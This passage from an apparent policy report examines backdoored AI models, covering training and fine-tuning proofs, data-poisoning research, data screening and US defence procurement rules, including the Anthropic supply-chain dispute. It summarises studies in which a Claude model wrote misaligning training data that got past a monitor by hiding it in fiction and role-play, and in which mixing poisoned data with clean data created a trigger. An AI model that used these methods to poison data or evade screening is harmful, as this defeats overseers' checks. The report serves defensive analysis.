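Their own system works with much larger models but proves how well a model scores on a test. The publisher commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some test texts, and the publisher proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Because the publisher commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the test. But a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger, just as a chip with a rare trigger passes its factory tests. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need such a proof, because they can run the test themselves.

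Proofs of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, are closer to practical use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural starting point because a developer can change a small add-on and leave the large original model fixed. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is designed to expose a developer that swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes the settings. This would help a company that hires a contractor to adapt a model the company already trusts. But if the original model has a backdoor, the contractor can follow every instruction, prove it, and still deliver a backdoored model.

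Keeping the data secret also prevents the user from searching them for poisoned examples. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which auditors can ask the publisher to prove the results of other calculations on the hidden data. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents mention a certain company, but would first have to suspect that the company's name was a trigger.

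### When the record is true but the data are harmful

A publisher could include its poisoned examples in the data it declares. Every re-run would then match and every proof would succeed, because the declared training did produce the weights. An auditor can know exactly what data went into a model without knowing what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues claim too much when they write that an exact replay lets an auditor be certain which biases a model may have.

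OPEN-1B's data contains 332 million documents, too many for anyone to read. At one a minute without a break, it would take more than 600 years. Most are web pages from public collections, and the team relied largely on filtering done by the collections' makers. An outsider could have planted harmful pages without Gensyn's knowledge, and the training record would still be accurate.

Auditors therefore have to screen the data with software, and an attacker can practise against that software. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. There was no limit on how often Claude could try its data on the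 monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a publisher trying to hide a backdoor would have much the same advantage if it could get a copy of the auditor's screening software.

Screening can also fail because the effect of some data depends on what else is in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting ones. In a harmless demonstration, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests containing a certain name. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added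 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German for 72 per cent of prompts containing the name and for no other prompts.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists taught the model to connect German with the name, because the name distinguished the poisoned lists from the clean ones. They found a weaker effect with harmful behaviour, where the share of misaligned answers rose from about 7 to 16 per cent when the trigger was present and didn't change without it.

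None of the number lists contained a German word, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem, and neither would training a trial model on each part of the data separately. An auditor would have had a better chance with a record of how the lists were made, including the instruction to answer in German. A training record should therefore show where any computer-generated data came from, although a dishonest publisher could lie about that too.

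Better screening does find some harmful data that older filters miss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used language models to predict what behaviour a set of training data would cause, then removed examples based on those predictions. This often reduced misalignment, even with a public collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. If a publisher has released its training data, auditors can screen it again whenever such methods improve, and can check the data behind models already in use for newly discovered kinds of poison.

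## Supplier rules applied to AI models

Buyers can choose which publishers to deal with even when they can't find a backdoor in a model or check how the publisher trained it. The US Department of Defense already accredits some chipmakers and refuses to buy from others. Since late 2025, Congress and the department have begun to apply similar rules to AI models.

### The 2026 defence act

Most of the new rules are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of them meant to speed up the use of AI. The table lists the provisions that most directly affect models from untrusted publishers.

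| Provision | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it cover open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, ban on named companies | DeepSeek, High Flyer or a related firm developed the AI | the department and its contractors | exact copies yes, other companies' adapted versions unclear |
| Section 1532, possible further bans | the developer has certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is on a US government list, and the secretary of defense finds a risk | the same, if the secretary issues guidance | the same |
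| Section 6604 | the product is the DeepSeek application or a successor | intelligence agencies and companies that run national security systems for them | perhaps not, if another program runs the weights |
| Section 1513 | a company agrees to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | that company | yes, but it doesn't bind a publisher that has no contract |
| Section 1533 | the department uses the model | the department | yes, whoever made or adapted them |

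Section 1532 resembles the ban on chips from three named Chinese companies. According to the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, an entry in the AI law database AGORA, the secretary had 30 days to order the removal of the banned AI. The ban extends to firms that DeepSeek's owner, High Flyer, owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20 per cent. The department doesn't have to show that a model contains a backdoor, and a clean test result doesn't lift the ban.

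The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, certain military operations or "mission critical functions", but must then take steps to reduce the risk. The exception for mission critical functions is odd, because a backdoor could do the most harm there.

Some summaries of section 1532 overstate its scope. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as banning systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text only requires the secretary to consider excluding those systems. In *FY 2026 NDAA*, the law firm King & Spalding (2026) advises that the ban on DeepSeek also applies to subcontractors, although the text mentions only contractors.

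Other governments have adopted similar bans. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices.

### Copies and adapted versions

Section 1532 bans AI based on who developed it, so a contractor can't avoid the ban by downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on its own computers in the United States, even with no internet connection. This makes sense as protection against backdoors, since a backdoor in the weights works wherever they run.

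It is less clear whether the ban applies if an American company trains DeepSeek's weights further and publishes the result under its own name. The ban covers "successor artificial intelligence", but the act doesn't define the phrase, which may mean only DeepSeek's own later models. A backdoor can survive further training, so an adapted model may be as dangerous as the original. The proposed rule for section 5949 addresses the equivalent problem in chips by covering products that contain a banned chip.

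An inspector could often recognise an adapted model by comparing its weights with DeepSeek's. It would be much harder to recognise a new model trained on DeepSeek's answers, and the act doesn't mention such models.

The rule for intelligence agencies, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*, may have a larger gap. It requires the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so it might not cover an analyst who loaded DeepSeek's weights into another company's program.

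### Security requirements and testing

The act creates no accreditation scheme for model developers like the one for chip suppliers. The closest equivalent is the security framework required by section 1513, which the department must write into its purchasing rules. The framework must build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for certifying its contractors' security. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) compares the act's approach to the past decade's bans on other technologies and security rules for defence contractors.

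According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover a model's weights, training data and source code, and address data poisoning and tampering. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The act sets no deadline for finishing the framework but requires a progress report within 180 days.

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, which lobbied for section 1513, argues that the purchasing rules will give vendors a commercial reason to build security in from the start. The act requires the secretary to weigh the benefits against the main drawback, slower development and deployment.

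Such rules could make it harder for an outsider to poison an honest developer's data or replace its weights. They would do much less to stop a developer from planting a backdoor itself, because it could keep its computers secure and still train the model however it liked. The act specifically mentions insider threats among the department's own staff but not among the developer's, whereas chip accreditation includes clearances for the supplier's staff.

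Section 1533 comes closer to requiring an examination of the product. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team from across the department has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must include tests, security requirements and documentation of how developers made their models. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, much as the NSA does for chips. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

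The definition of a major system leaves out some systems that could be very dangerous. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users a year and be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. A model that helps 40 people choose military targets wouldn't qualify, however serious a failure would be. The NSA's levels for chips have no minimum number of users.

As with off-the-shelf chips, the documentation requirement will be hard to apply to open weights, but the department can refuse to use a model if its publisher won't explain how it was trained. Section 1533 also doesn't specify a test for backdoors, so a lot will depend on the methods the team chooses.

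Two other provisions of the act could help. The act required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days that covers model tampering and supply chain attacks, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It also required a report, due on 31 August 2026, on the risks of AI that staff use with or without permission, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

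### Anthropic and the supply-chain-risk laws

The department can also exclude suppliers that Congress hasn't named. Two laws allow this when a supplier presents a "supply chain risk", and in March 2026 the department used both against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began. The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the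 department would designate the company a supply chain risk.

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation. He also cited the company's terms of use, its increasingly hostile statements to the press, and a report that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation.

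On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under the older law, section 3252, was illegal. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism. The record also didn't show that the department had considered less drastic measures, as the law requires.

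The evidence about Michael's technical concerns was one-sided in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It could change the model only by supplying a new one, which the department and cloud companies would test before use. By the end of the case, the department accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

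Anthropic's evidence answers the concern about remote interference, but it can't rule out a backdoor that was in the weights from the start. Any developer's models could have such a backdoor, so this was no reason to single out Anthropic. Trust in the maker still matters when a buyer can't fully inspect the product, and Lin accepted that the department could choose its own AI suppliers. The ruling was about the penalties the department had imposed and its reasons for them.

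Anthropic had already passed some of the vetting that chip suppliers undergo. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also clears trusted chip suppliers, had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. As with chips, the clearance gave little information about the product, and the department later declared the company a risk anyway.

### A second court disagrees

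On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling allowed the department to keep removing Claude from its systems, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary.

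This designation rested on a 2018 law that defines risk differently from section 3252. The 2018 law covers actions that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system, while section 3252 ends its list with "otherwise subvert". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without secrecy or bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

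The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology can endanger an operation even without intending sabotage. It also said that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling treats openly stated contract terms like sabotage. A company that enforces its terms of use could then be excluded from government work, which might discourage others from selling to the military.

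Both sides have a point about the risk to operations, but the broad definition makes a designation less useful as a warning about backdoors. A buyer can read a usage restriction in the contract and decide whether to accept it, but a backdoor works only if the buyer doesn't know about it. Under the majority's reading, either one could lead to the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

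Government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. If Michael had been right to fear a backdoor, the model could still have put a security hole in that software. Section 1532 is stricter, because it bars contractors from using DeepSeek's AI for any part of their work for the department.

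It is also unclear whether section 3252 could be used against the publisher of free weights. The department's regulations define the items the section covers as information technology "purchased for inclusion" in a national security system, and a contractor that downloads a model may not have purchased anything.

### Proposed rules

By mid-October 2026 the House of Representatives had passed its version of the next defence act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Text from a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate bill on govinfo, the government's document site, includes the theft of model weights among the incidents it covers and defines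 a class of contractors that supply frontier models to the department. If one user found a backdoor, a reporting program could warn others, but it wouldn't vouch for a developer beforehand.

A separate 2025 bill would ban Chinese AI throughout the federal government, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

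An executive order that Trump signed on 20 July 2026 could make it easier to find models inside other products. Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* that the department must write rules requiring contractors to vet their suppliers for foreign ownership or control. Contractors would also have to submit a complete list of the parts, materials and software in their products. The department must write its guidance by 16 January 2027, and the regulations are due within 90 days after that.

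The order covers software but has no specific rule for AI models. If the department required contractors to list each model and the weights it was adapted from, it could find out whether a product with an American name contained an adapted version of a banned model. The department would still have to decide whether the ban applied to that version. The requirement would also depend on contractors knowing where their models came from, and many have struggled to provide this information for ordinary parts.
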